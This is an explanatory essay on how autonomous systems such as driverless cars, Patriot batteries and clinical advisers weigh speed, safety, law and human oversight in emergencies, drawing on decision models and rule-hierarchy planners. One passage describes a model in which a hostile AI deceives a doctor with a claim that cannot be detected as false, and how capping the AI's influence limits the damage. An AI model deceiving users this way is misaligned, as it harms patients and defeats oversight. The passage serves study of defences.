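# Speed, Safety, Law and Human Judgment in Autonomous Emergency Decisions

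## The four demands and how they come into conflict

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without human control. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) treats this independence as a matter of degree. A car that drives itself through a city is near the top of the paper's scale, because people have handed over both the decision and the action. Software that only advises is near the bottom. One example is AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis but leaves the prescribing to the doctor. Weapons also fall on this scale, and the crew of an air-defence battery can make it more or less autonomous by changing its mode.

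In an emergency, an autonomous system faces four demands at once: to act in time, to avoid harm, to obey the law, and to leave the decision to a person. These demands rarely conflict in routine operation, because the system has time to check for harm, wait until the rules permit the action, and ask somebody, but an emergency leaves too little time for these steps.

### Four demands on one decision

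How fast a decision must be made depends on the danger. Each danger has a decision window, the time between when a person or sensor can first detect it and when acting no longer helps. A driver whose automation fails just before a curve may have two seconds, while AI Clinician works over four-hour periods, which should leave a doctor time to question its advice.

Safety means avoiding harm, though in practice regulators ask for low risk rather than none. United Nations rules for driverless vehicles require a manufacturer to show that its driving system poses "no unreasonable risk" (UN News, 2026). There is less agreement about whose harm counts. Engineers have mostly counted collisions, but *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also lists interference with emergency crews as a safety problem, even though nobody had definitively shown that the interference injured anyone.

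Legal requirements overlap with safety but don't fully match it. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with British driving law. A speed limit is a fixed threshold, so a prosecutor need only prove how fast the car was going. Careless driving is a looser standard, which a court applies by asking what a competent and careful driver would have done. Someone who keeps to the speed limit in bad weather can therefore still commit an offence. Software can easily compare a speed with a limit, but a standard that lawmakers wrote for human drivers is much harder to turn into code.

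The demand for human judgment comes partly from the wish to have someone answer for the result. Burton and colleagues name two conditions for holding a person morally responsible, both going back to Aristotle. The person must have had control over the action, and must have understood it and its likely consequences. Someone who presses "approve" with neither control nor understanding adds very little judgment to the decision.

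### A red light and an ambulance

Suppose a driverless car is first in line at a red light on a narrow street, with parked cars on both sides. An ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. The car can make room only by edging over the stop line into the junction, where cross traffic has a green light. The signal will change in forty seconds. A remote assistant, a staff member who can advise the car or approve its plans over a network, would need about twenty seconds to connect, look at the camera images and answer. The case and its numbers are invented.

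The decision window starts when the car's microphones pick up the siren and ends when the light turns green, because the car can then drive off.

Speed conflicts with law when a car can make way for an ambulance at once only by passing a red light. The written British rules put the law first. Under Rule 219 of the Highway Code, drivers should let an emergency vehicle pass "while complying with all traffic signs". Obstructing an emergency vehicle is also an offence, but according to *Be Blue Light Aware*, an advice page from the English ambulance service SECAmb, a driver who could make way only by committing an offence should stay put. In practice, Reed and colleagues observe, human drivers can use their discretion to pass a red light for an ambulance, and the authorities often let minor breaches go. A driverless car is less likely to benefit from that leniency because it logs its own position,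 speed and braking, which creates a record of the offence.

Speed conflicts with safety too, because a quick check of the cross traffic misses more than a slow one. Safety and law conflict when the junction is plainly empty and the patient in the ambulance is dying, because stopping at the red light is then more dangerous than driving through it. Stopping still has some safety benefit, though, because other drivers rely on it and, as Reed and colleagues point out, a car that does something unexpected creates a risk of its own.

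Asking the remote assistant uses up half the window, so human judgment conflicts with speed. It can also conflict with safety if the assistant has a delayed or partial view of the junction and approves a move that the car's own sensors would have ruled out. The conflict with law arises because the car may lawfully pass a red light on the instruction of a police officer at the junction, but not on the same instruction from a remote assistant. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes how officers may overrule signals and direct vehicles by hand, so the rules in force at such a scene depend on who is giving the instructions.

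### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military planners use three terms for the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and no person can step in. The car at the light would wait for the assistant's approval in the first case, start to roll while the assistant watched in the second, and decide alone in the third.

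One weapon can offer more than one of these arrangements. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a semiautomatic mode, in which it picks out threatening targets and the crew fires, and an automatic mode, in which it fires on targets that meet preset criteria unless someone stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the system was in semiautomatic mode and a person had confirmed the shot.

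So a system can fit the label even if the person who has to press the button is unable to judge. Bonnefon and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report for the European Commission, would let a car pass a decision to a human operator only if the operator has enough time, information and training. They cite a simulator study in which the automation failed suddenly just before a curve. Drivers had two seconds to react, and none kept the car on the road. In other simulator studies, professional truck drivers coped well with handovers, but they had enough warning and the situations were not critical.

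Information is as hard to guarantee as time. Kröger and Brettin (2026) write in *Automated vehicles* that a remote operator helping a stranded car needs reliable live data on the vehicle, its interior and its surroundings, and a stable, protected radio link with low enough delay. The operator may also be responsible for several vehicles, and may suddenly have to think hard after hours with almost nothing to do. Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make errors under these conditions, though fewer as they gain experience, and conclude that there are limits to handing a person a dilemma that the machine could not resolve.

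Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, or errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine.

### Default action and safe state

If nobody answers before the window closes, the system takes its default action, which depends largely on the human's position. If a Patriot crew does not respond, the system holds its interceptor in semiautomatic mode and fires it in automatic mode. Neither default is cautious in itself, because holding fire may let a real missile through. Requiring the car at the light to get approval before crossing the line means it will stay still whenever the control room is too busy to answer. When windows are short and answers are slow, the designer who chose the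 default has in effect made the decision, perhaps years earlier.

Many designs fall back on a safe state, the condition a system adopts when it cannot continue. For road vehicles, this is usually called a "minimal risk condition". The British Standards Institution's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a collision or other loss when the trip cannot go on. The right place to stop varies. In Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *minimal risk condition*, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt on the spot. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance on the UN rules, gives possible end points ranging from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking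 spot.

A term that covers such a wide range leaves unclear whether a bad stop counts as a success. A post at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed splitting the idea in two. The "attainable" condition is the best stop the driving system can manage in its present state. The "expected" condition is the best stop the rest of the vehicle and the road would allow if the driving system were working properly. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the two are the same, because no driver could reach the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, they differ. The car can still roll to the shoulder, but the software can no longer detect the way there, so the car stops in a live lane. On this account, the driving system has then failed, even if it did the best it could. Without the distinction, any system that reliably stops somewhere meets the standard by definition.

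The gap remained in 2026. In April, SAE, the engineering body whose standard J3016 defines "minimal risk condition", commented on the draft UN rules, which use the phrase "mitigated risk condition" instead. *ADS* (2026), the comment, proposed new wording for the item on reporting a failure to achieve that condition and kept the existing list of cases that require a report. In its rationale, SAE noted that the rules do not require a report when a car achieves the condition in an unsafe stopping place, a term the rules do not define.

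A safe stop assumes, as Tandon and colleagues point out, that the surroundings will adapt to a stationary vehicle. On an empty road at night, a car that pulls over with its hazard lights on has removed most of the danger it posed, and it can wait an hour for a technician. At a fire, the same stop may block the only lane an engine can use or put the car between the crew and the hydrant. Firefighters and paramedics make decisions in seconds, and a crew that has to get a driverless car moved through a remote assistant loses time it needs for the emergency. San Francisco's emergency services have reported dozens of cases of interference by driverless taxis. Kröger and Brettin make the general point that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state for the situation at hand and need not be safe.

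### Three ways to settle a conflict

One way is a fixed order of priority, which designers or lawmakers set in advance. If law always outranks speed, the car stays behind the line without any calculation. Airbus builds some of this into its airliners, whose controls stop pilots from exceeding certain limits. People can inspect the order beforehand, argue about it, and predict what the machine will do, but they have to agree on it first. When the UK's Law Commissions consulted on driverless cars, 56% of respondents thought it acceptable for one to mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass, and 52% to avoid an accident, according to IAM RoadSmart's *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019). Official sources disagree as well. Bonnefon and colleagues give mounting a kerb for an emergency vehicle as an example of a breach that may be ethically permissible, while under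 Rule 219 drivers should avoid it. A fixed order also covers only the situations that the people who set it foresaw. Burton and colleagues mention drivers who cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. Other motorists expect this, and a car that doesn't do it may be hit from behind.

Instead of following a ranking set in advance, the system can estimate the harm likely to follow from obeying the rule and from breaking it, and choose the less harmful option. Reed and colleagues favour a version of this, in which public bodies, with input from citizens, would define "ethical goal functions" specifying how much each kind of outcome matters, and manufacturers would build cars to optimise them. This approach handles cases that no rule-writer foresaw, but it needs numbers that may not exist. The car at the light cannot tell whether the ambulance is carrying a patient in cardiac arrest or one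 with a sprained ankle. Its decision can also change from one moment to the next if its perception of the junction is unstable. Burton and colleagues describe how a learned vision system might rate an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, though a human eye would see no difference between the frames.

A handover leaves a person to resolve the conflict. Boeing's airliners are closer to this approach, since the pilot can override the warnings and has final authority. Kahn and colleagues find that both manufacturers have strong safety records, so aviation does not show that either limits or human authority must take priority. A handover keeps responsibility with a person, where people are used to finding it, provided that the person has enough time, information and training. It always uses some of the time available for the decision.

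Bonnefon and colleagues leave room for three responses when a traffic rule conflicts with safety. Policymakers could change the rule, have the car hand control to a human who may decide to break it, or let the car break it and give the courts an explanation afterwards. In practice, a design is likely to mix these. The car might ask the assistant, wait fifteen seconds, and stay where it is if no answer comes. This combines a handover with a fixed rule, and someone has to choose the time limit in advance.

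### What kinds of evidence there are

Evidence on how systems settle these conflicts, or fail to, comes from very different places, and each kind suits a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematical models | Given stated odds and costs, when should a machine act and when should it wait for a person? |
| Software designs | Can engineers write down an order among safety, law and instructions that a machine can apply? |
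| Legal texts, civil and military | What may a machine do in an emergency, and who answers for it? |
| Accident investigations | How did a particular crew and machine go wrong together? |
| Records of deployed vehicles | What happens at real emergencies, as far as anyone reports it? |
| Trials in emergency medicine | Does a machine's advice change what staff do, and how patients fare? |
| Laboratory experiments on people | How often do people under time pressure follow a machine that is wrong? |
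| Tests of AI models in simulated crises | What do AI models choose when the crisis is made up? |

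## Mathematical models of when to act and when to wait for a person

Once people decide what a life or a minute is worth, which mathematics cannot determine, a model can show which choice has the lowest average loss and how far a value must change before a different choice becomes better. Four simple models cover much of the problem: whether to ask a person, how sure to be before acting on a threat, how long to keep gathering evidence, and what happens when many machines ask at the same time. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

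### The cost of asking

Suppose a machine has chosen an action and can either carry it out now or ask a person to decide. A wrong action causes harm H. The machine is wrong with probability p and the person with probability h, which is usually smaller. Each second of delay costs d, and an answer takes t seconds. Acting alone then costs p × H on average, while asking costs h × H + d × t. The machine should act alone when

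(p − h) × H < d × t

The left side is the harm that the person's better judgment would prevent, and the right side is the harm done by waiting. With H = 100, p = 0.05, h = 0.02 and d = 0.2, the person's judgment would prevent 3 units of harm and each second of waiting adds 0.2, so the break-even wait is 15 seconds. If these figures held for the car at the red light, whose remote assistant needs about twenty seconds, the car should decide alone. If the harm from a wrong act doubled, the break-even wait would be 30 seconds and the car should ask the assistant.

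The formula assumes that somebody always answers. In an emergency the decision window may close first, so the calculation must include the loss from the default action. Suppose the window is 30 seconds long and the answers that arrive in time take 10 seconds on average. An answered request has a loss of 4, with 2 from the person's errors and 2 from the delay. If nobody answers, and the default is for the machine to carry out its own choice at the last moment, the loss is 11, with 5 from the machine's choice and 6 from the delay. Acting at once has a loss of 5, so asking is better only if the chance of an answer in time is above 6/7, or about 86%. If the default is instead to do nothing, and missing the window has a loss of 40, the chance must be above 35/36, or about 97%, even though the person and the machine perform no differently.

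Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, give a general version of this calculation. They needed it for Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used for over six months. Each assistant, called Friday, made decisions such as whether to tell colleagues that its user would miss a meeting. An early version waited indefinitely for its user to reply, while the other attendees wasted time. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted by itself. Once, when the limit ran out, Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

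The general formula accounts for both failures by adding two terms. The first is the value of the person's decision minus the harm from waiting, weighted by the chance of a reply at each moment up to a time T. The second is the value of the machine's decision at T minus the harm from the whole wait, weighted by the chance that no reply has come. Waiting indefinitely scores badly when the harm from delay rises steeply. A fixed time limit scores well when the machine's judgment is about as good as the person's, and very badly when the person's is ten times better.

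Scerri and colleagues also prove that a machine should take a decision back if, at some moment, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the gap in quality between the person's decision and its own. If losses from delay grow at a steady rate and a reply is equally likely at every moment, the case for waiting never changes, so a machine that was right to ask should keep waiting. A time limit therefore needs some justification, such as a deadline, losses that accelerate, or a silence long enough to suggest that nobody is there. Emergencies usually involve at least one of these.

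The machine can also give a person more time to respond. Friday could postpone a meeting, which annoyed people but gave the user longer to reply. Postponing helped most when the user was moderately likely to reply, because a user who was very unlikely to answer would not use the extra time and one who was very likely to answer did not need it. One Friday agent, following a rule it had learned, postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. A car can likewise gain time by slowing down while it calls for help, provided that the slow car is not itself an obstruction.

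### Acting on an uncertain threat

It is often uncertain whether there is any danger. The machine then needs a threshold, the probability of danger above which acting is better than holding back. Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to treat before a diagnosis is certain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard formula for the threshold, 1/(1 + B/H), which comes from earlier work by Pauker and Kassirer. Here B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not.

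In air defence, B is the cost of a miss and H the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs 100 and a false alarm only wastes an interceptor worth 25, the battery should fire when the probability that the target is hostile exceeds 20%. If a false alarm instead means shooting down a friendly aircraft, as happened with Patriot in 2003, and H is 1,000, the threshold rises to 91%. *Removable Defects* (2026) describes such a threshold as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and holds that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change.

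The probability that an alert is right depends on how common real threats are. Suppose a radar is following 1,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile, and a detector flags 99% of hostile objects and 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag 9.9 of the 10 hostile objects and 9.9 of the 990 harmless ones, so half of its alerts will be right.

| Hostile tracks per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
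|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |

With 10 hostile tracks, an alert is well above the 20% threshold but far below the 91% one. With 100, as in a large raid, it narrowly passes the 91% threshold too. The same alert from the same detector can therefore justify firing on one day but not on another, and the crew needs information from another source to know whether a large raid is under way.

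Ignoring this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Computer security specialists have studied it for decades because attackers are a tiny share of users. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. Erbacher (2022), in the US Army Research Laboratory paper *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that Axelsson's warning still applied.

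Stricter criteria cut false alarms very quickly, but as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) notes, they usually also miss a larger share of true targets. A second detector may help more. If it is as good as the first and fully independent, its alert raises the probability of a real threat from 50% to 99%. A second reading from the same radar adds much less, because the same fault can affect both readings. Acting on every alert is costly, but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on a waiting time to address this dilemma.

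Waiting for better evidence uses up the time available to act. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an intelligence analyst who must decide in each period whether to alert a national leader or wait for more signals. Every alert carries a penalty, whether true or false. A warning that leaves less time than the response plan requires counts as a failure, the same as no warning. Blum and Paté-Cornell apply the model to the weeks before Pearl Harbor, when analysts misread a strong piece of evidence, the Japanese fleet's radio silence. Any particular attack was fairly unlikely, but the consequences were grave enough that the calculation would have been useful. The reconstruction benefits from hindsight, since Blum and Paté-Cornell knew which signals would matter. Even so, a low probability is not enough reason to wait if the response needs a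 long lead time.

### Speed against accuracy

The statistician Abraham Wald devised the classic test for deciding how long a machine should keep looking. It takes readings one at a time, keeps a running score of how strongly they favour one explanation over another, and stops when the score reaches an upper or lower boundary. *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) explains that, for independent readings of the same kind, no test with the same error rate decides faster on average.

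Suppose a sensor reports five times a second whether the object ahead is a pedestrian. Each report is right 70% of the time, and at the start both answers are equally likely. If the car decides as soon as one answer leads by three reports, it will be right about 93% of the time and take 1.3 seconds on average. If it waits for a lead of six, it will be right 99.4% of the time but take 3 seconds on average. If the car must decide within two seconds, the more accurate rule will be too slow more than half the time.

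The best boundary between waiting and acting depends on the penalty assigned to a false alarm. *Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations* (2015) calculated when health officials should announce an outbreak. Tripling that penalty lengthened the average wait from 6.8 to 9.6 time units and cut the chance of a false announcement from 21.4% to 5.3%.

Wald's boundaries are flat, but *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) proves that with a cap on the number of readings, the upper boundary can only stay level or fall, so the machine may act on weaker evidence as the limit approaches. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) considers tests with a deadline but no penalty for delay before it. For data that follow a bell curve, the best such test never reports a detection before the deadline. A detector built that way would leave a human supervisor no time to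 judge, so designers who want a person to have that time have to penalize delay before the deadline.

Planning takes time, as sensing does. An "anytime algorithm" keeps a usable answer ready and improves it until interrupted. A planner that doesn't work this way may have no answer when time runs out. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tested AI agents on simulated tasks that continued while the agents were thinking. As the time allowance shrank, a slow planner's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while the score of AgileThinker, which combines quick reactions with slower planning, fell from 0.90 to 0.58.

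Training under time limits seems to help more. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), two methods trained that way earned 83% and 61% of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks, averaged over all levels of time pressure. AgileThinker, without such training, earned 18%. The right amount of thought can also change within a single task. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) gives the example of Tetris, where a model has time to compare placements while a piece is high up but must cut its reasoning short as the piece nears the stack. None of these tasks is an emergency, but the results suggest that a system's accuracy with unlimited time is a poor predictor of its accuracy under time pressure.

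Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, argue that how much accuracy a driverless car should give up for a faster decision is a question of policy as well as engineering. The car is a network of cameras, radar and other sensors that may give conflicting readings of what is ahead, and reconciling them takes time. Designers of other networks make the same trade-off to suit their purposes. A social media site may show comments out of order rather than keep users waiting, while a cash machine keeps customers waiting so that their balance is right.

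No single trade-off between speed and accuracy suits a car in every situation. On an empty country road, it may be safer to take longer to identify a distant figure, but in a busy city, an extra half-second spent identifying a jaywalker could be catastrophic. Cooper and Levy therefore compare the trade-off to a movable dial. Its setting affects who bears the risk, since an abrupt stop may injure the passenger and a late one may kill a pedestrian. If manufacturers bury the setting in low-level code, their engineers make that choice without public debate. US road-safety regulators make this more likely because they let manufacturers certify their own cars and rely mainly on recalls afterwards. Cooper and Levy want computer scientists to build tools that let regulators see how a car handles the trade-off, both before approval and after a crash.

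Cooper and Levy's main example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's sensors gave conflicting information, and for over six seconds it failed to settle on what to do. Other errors contributed, and the backup driver was not paying attention. The crash supports the call for outside scrutiny, but it is an awkward example of a trade-off between speed and accuracy. There were no other cars on the road, and Cooper and Levy themselves think the car could probably have slowed down safely, which would have given it time to resolve the conflict accurately. Their argument also makes regulation harder. If the right balance between speed and accuracy varies from street to street, regulators have to judge the rule a car uses to adjust that balance, rather than just set a minimum standard of accuracy.

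### A queue for approvals

The break-even formula treats the time for an answer as fixed, but that time depends on how many other machines need help at once. Suppose a robotaxi company has 20 remote assistants who take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can handle 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, with 20 requests a minute, half the assistants are free on average and requests rarely wait. If requests rise to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 300 after 15 minutes. A new request then waits 7.5 minutes. Even if demand then drops back to 20 a minute, the assistants need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

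Emergencies produce this kind of surge. On most days, cars need help for unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out. A flood, or a power cut that knocks out traffic lights, as in the San Francisco blackout, can stop many cars within minutes. A company that staffs for average demand, even with a generous margin, may have far too few people when most of its cars need help.

The queue also changes which decisions are worth referring to a person. If a wrong act causes a loss of 400 and the other figures stay the same, the break-even wait is 60 seconds. Handling takes 30 seconds, which leaves 30 for the queue, or a backlog of 20 requests. In the surge, the backlog passes 20 after one minute. From then on, a car does better on average by acting alone, even though its designers may have wanted a person to decide in just this kind of situation.

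The company could hire more staff, but it would need 30 just to keep pace with the surge. Since many of the cars have the same problem, it could instead send one instruction to the whole fleet, or authorize the cars in advance to handle that situation themselves. Both options would remove the queue, but a wrong instruction would make every car act wrongly at once.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this kind of congestion among AI agents that share one human supervisor. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask the supervisor, or work on other parts of its task. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, a policy of always asking performed 31% worse on average than the best possible policy. The gap was 6% when the supervisor was always available and 60% when the supervisor was available a quarter of the time.

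They also prove that no score based on each request alone can always pick the right one to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, B should go first, because A's agent will probably find the answer itself and leave the person free. A control room that sorts requests by urgency can therefore get the order wrong.

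Wang and colleagues also find that an agent that still has useful work to do should often ask early, carry on working, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. This suggests that a driverless car should call the assistant when it first detects a siren, rather than waiting until it is stuck. Their model leaves out some important features of emergencies. An agent cannot act on a guess, so there is no default action. The model also treats the person's availability in one period as unrelated to their availability in the next, whereas in a disaster a busy control room is likely to stay busy.

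### Delegation to an agent with different values

The models so far assume that the person and the machine want the same outcome. Recent work in decision theory drops that assumption and examines when a person, called the principal, should hand decisions to an agent with different values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes handing over every possible decision from handing over decisions of a particular kind.

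Handing every decision to the agent is very hard to justify. Dorst and colleagues had already proved that, even if the principal and agent share values, the principal must trust the agent's expectations completely. Whenever she learns that the agent expects an option to yield at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that much too. Herrmann and colleagues extend the result to agents whose values may differ. For the principal to prefer the agent's choice in every case, the agent must prefer any option that she would prefer after learning its beliefs and values, which in practice means near-perfect alignment.

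Handing over one kind of decision can make sense with much less agreement if the agent knows more. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Bob sees one value that is not in the box, but he values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, and she cannot tell which. If Alice decides by herself, she opens the box and gets 2 on average. If Bob shared her values, his extra information would raise her average by 0.33, to 2.33. His different values lower it by 0.42, to 1.92 across the twelve equally likely cases, so she should keep the decision. If he undervalued the contents by 1 instead of 3, her average would be 2.17 and she should let him decide.

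The options open to the agent matter too. An interceptor may have to launch before any person could respond, so a decision by a machine with imperfect values may still be better than no decision. But extra options can make things worse if some of them are disastrous. These results favour giving machines only narrow authority in emergencies. For example, permission to cross a stop line for an ambulance when the junction is empty is much easier to justify than permission to break traffic law whenever that seems best.

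*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a user who cannot tell whether an AI is helpful or hostile. Suppose a risky treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the rest, and each correct treatment scores 1 while each mistaken one scores −1. Without more information, the doctor should treat nobody, which scores zero. The doctor then asks the AI what share of patients need treatment in each of two groups, one with 40% of the patients and one with 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and a helpful AI reports this, so the doctor scores 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI can instead claim that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and none of the smaller group do. This claim fits the known total of 40%, so the doctor cannot detect the lie, treats only the larger group, where nobody needs treatment, and scores −0.6 per patient.

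To protect against a hostile AI, Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting the share of cases that the AI can influence. If the doctor knows that a quarter of patients need treatment, and the AI may single out only 1% of patients, a hostile AI can cause mistaken treatment of at most 1%. The limit also caps the good that a helpful AI can do. These results assume ideally rational parties, and Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that systems based on neural networks may have inconsistent preferences.

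### Disputed costs and unknown probabilities

All of these calculations require someone to judge how bad each harm is, and people disagree. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how much this can matter by adding the patient's own values to the medical threshold. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of the harm from a disease that injures 10% of those who have it. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as the disease should take the drug if the probability of disease is above 25%. For a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the threshold is 50%. An ambulance crew, a car's passenger and a pedestrian at the junction may disagree by more than a factor of two, but the car can have only one setting. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have not widely used the threshold model because its answers seemed implausibly far from what doctors do. The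 doctors may be wrong, or the model may leave out something they care about.

The probabilities are no easier to estimate. If the machine's error rate in the first model were 3% instead of 5%, the break-even wait would fall from 15 seconds to 5 seconds. Measuring an error rate of around 4% to within two percentage points takes nearly 400 comparable emergencies, and for rare events there may never be that many. But small errors in the inputs are not always serious. When Wang and colleagues gave their best policy wrong probabilities, its average cost stayed within 1% of the optimum, although the worst single case was 10% above it.

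Engineers sometimes set an alarm threshold without knowing how likely an attack is. *Combating the Control Signal Spoofing Attack in UAV Systems* (2018) describes a detector for forged commands to drones. Its designers had no estimate of how often attacks occur, so they fixed an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold from that. This gives a usable detector, but it doesn't establish how likely an alert is to be right, which a crew needs to know before firing.

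A system can convert the same evidence into probabilities in different ways. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) gives the example of a system that must label a contact as friend, neutral, hostile or unknown, and that shows the operator every label whose probability is above a fixed threshold. With the same evidence and threshold, the system showed two, three or four labels, depending on the conversion method.

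The person's error rate, h, may be the least certain figure. The first model treats h as fixed and independent of the machine's errors. That is doubtful, because a person affected by automation bias will repeat many of those errors. If h rises from 0.02 to 0.045, the break-even wait falls from 15 seconds to 2.5, which is barely enough time to read the request.

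## Software designs that rank safety, law and instructions

A rule hierarchy is an order of priority that settles which rule a machine may break to satisfy another. Unlike the models in the previous section, it doesn't need a figure for every kind of harm. Engineers who rank avoiding people above staying in lane, for example, don't have to score injuries and lane departures on the same scale. But they do have to fix the order before the emergency and write each rule so that software can measure how badly a plan would break it.

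### Rulebooks

One format for such hierarchies is the rulebook. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe it as the basis of the driverless cars at their company, nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that assigns every possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations.

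How a violation is measured matters most when the car has to break the rule. If a speed limit were scored only as pass or fail, a car that had to exceed it briefly would not improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues instead count the time spent above the limit, and suggest multiplying it by how far over the car is. For collisions with people, they measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a crash will still brake. They don't rule out any outcome completely, because sometimes every option is terrible and the car must still choose one.

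The rules are only partially ordered, so designers can rank one rule above another, give the two equal rank, or leave them unranked. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B does, there is a higher-ranked rule that A breaks less badly. For example, a car might be able to pass a stationary vehicle closely within its own lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. If the rules on clearance and lane-keeping are unranked, neither plan is better and the car may choose either. The car must cross the boundary if clearance ranks higher, and stay in its lane if lane-keeping does.

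A change in the ranking can also change who gets hit. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false input showing two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that route left more distance for braking. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed but in a better legal position.

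### Minimum-violation planning

A rulebook ranks outcomes, but a planner still has to find a good one. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, studied goals that a car can reach only by breaking some of its safety rules, and looked for the route that breaks them least. When the rules are ranked, the planner compares candidate plans on the top rule and keeps those that break it least. It then compares the remaining plans on the next rule, and so on until one plan is left.

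In an invented example, a driverless car is moving slowly along a narrow street with a fire engine behind it. The car could let the engine pass by crossing a solid line into a cycle lane, but a cyclist is coming up in that lane. The next side road is 25 seconds away.

| Rule, highest priority first | Stay in lane | Cross at once | Let the cyclist pass, then cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe gap from people (metres short) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
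| Make way for the fire engine (seconds of delay) | 25 | 2 | 6 |
| Stay behind the solid line (seconds over it) | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The first rule eliminates crossing at once. Under the second, the car waits for the cyclist and then crosses, because this delays the fire engine 19 seconds less than staying in lane. The time over the line doesn't affect the choice. If lawmakers rank the solid-line rule above the fire-engine rule, the car stays in lane and delays the engine by 25 seconds. If they leave those two rules unranked, the car may either wait and then cross or stay in lane, and crossing at once is still worse than either.

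*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a method that starts by requiring the car to follow every rule. If no plan can do that, the method drops rules, starting with the least important, until a plan becomes possible. In one simulated street with parked cars and pedestrians, dropping the minimum speed rule was enough.

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) tested a planner with twelve ranked rules. Making way for an ambulance came third, below the car's physical limits and collision avoidance but above staying in lane. At a busy simulated junction, the car moved out of its lane to let an ambulance pass and then returned. When another driver cut in front of it, the car braked hard.

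The car must finish the calculation in the time it has to decide. Optimising one rule at a time took 4.9 seconds on average across 1,750 simulated scenarios and found no workable plan in 51.3% of them. Halder and colleagues combine each plan's scores into one number, with the most important rules in the leading digits, so the plan with the smallest number is the best. This took 0.38 seconds. The simulated car replans every 0.2 seconds, so the method would need to be about twice as fast to keep up on a real road.

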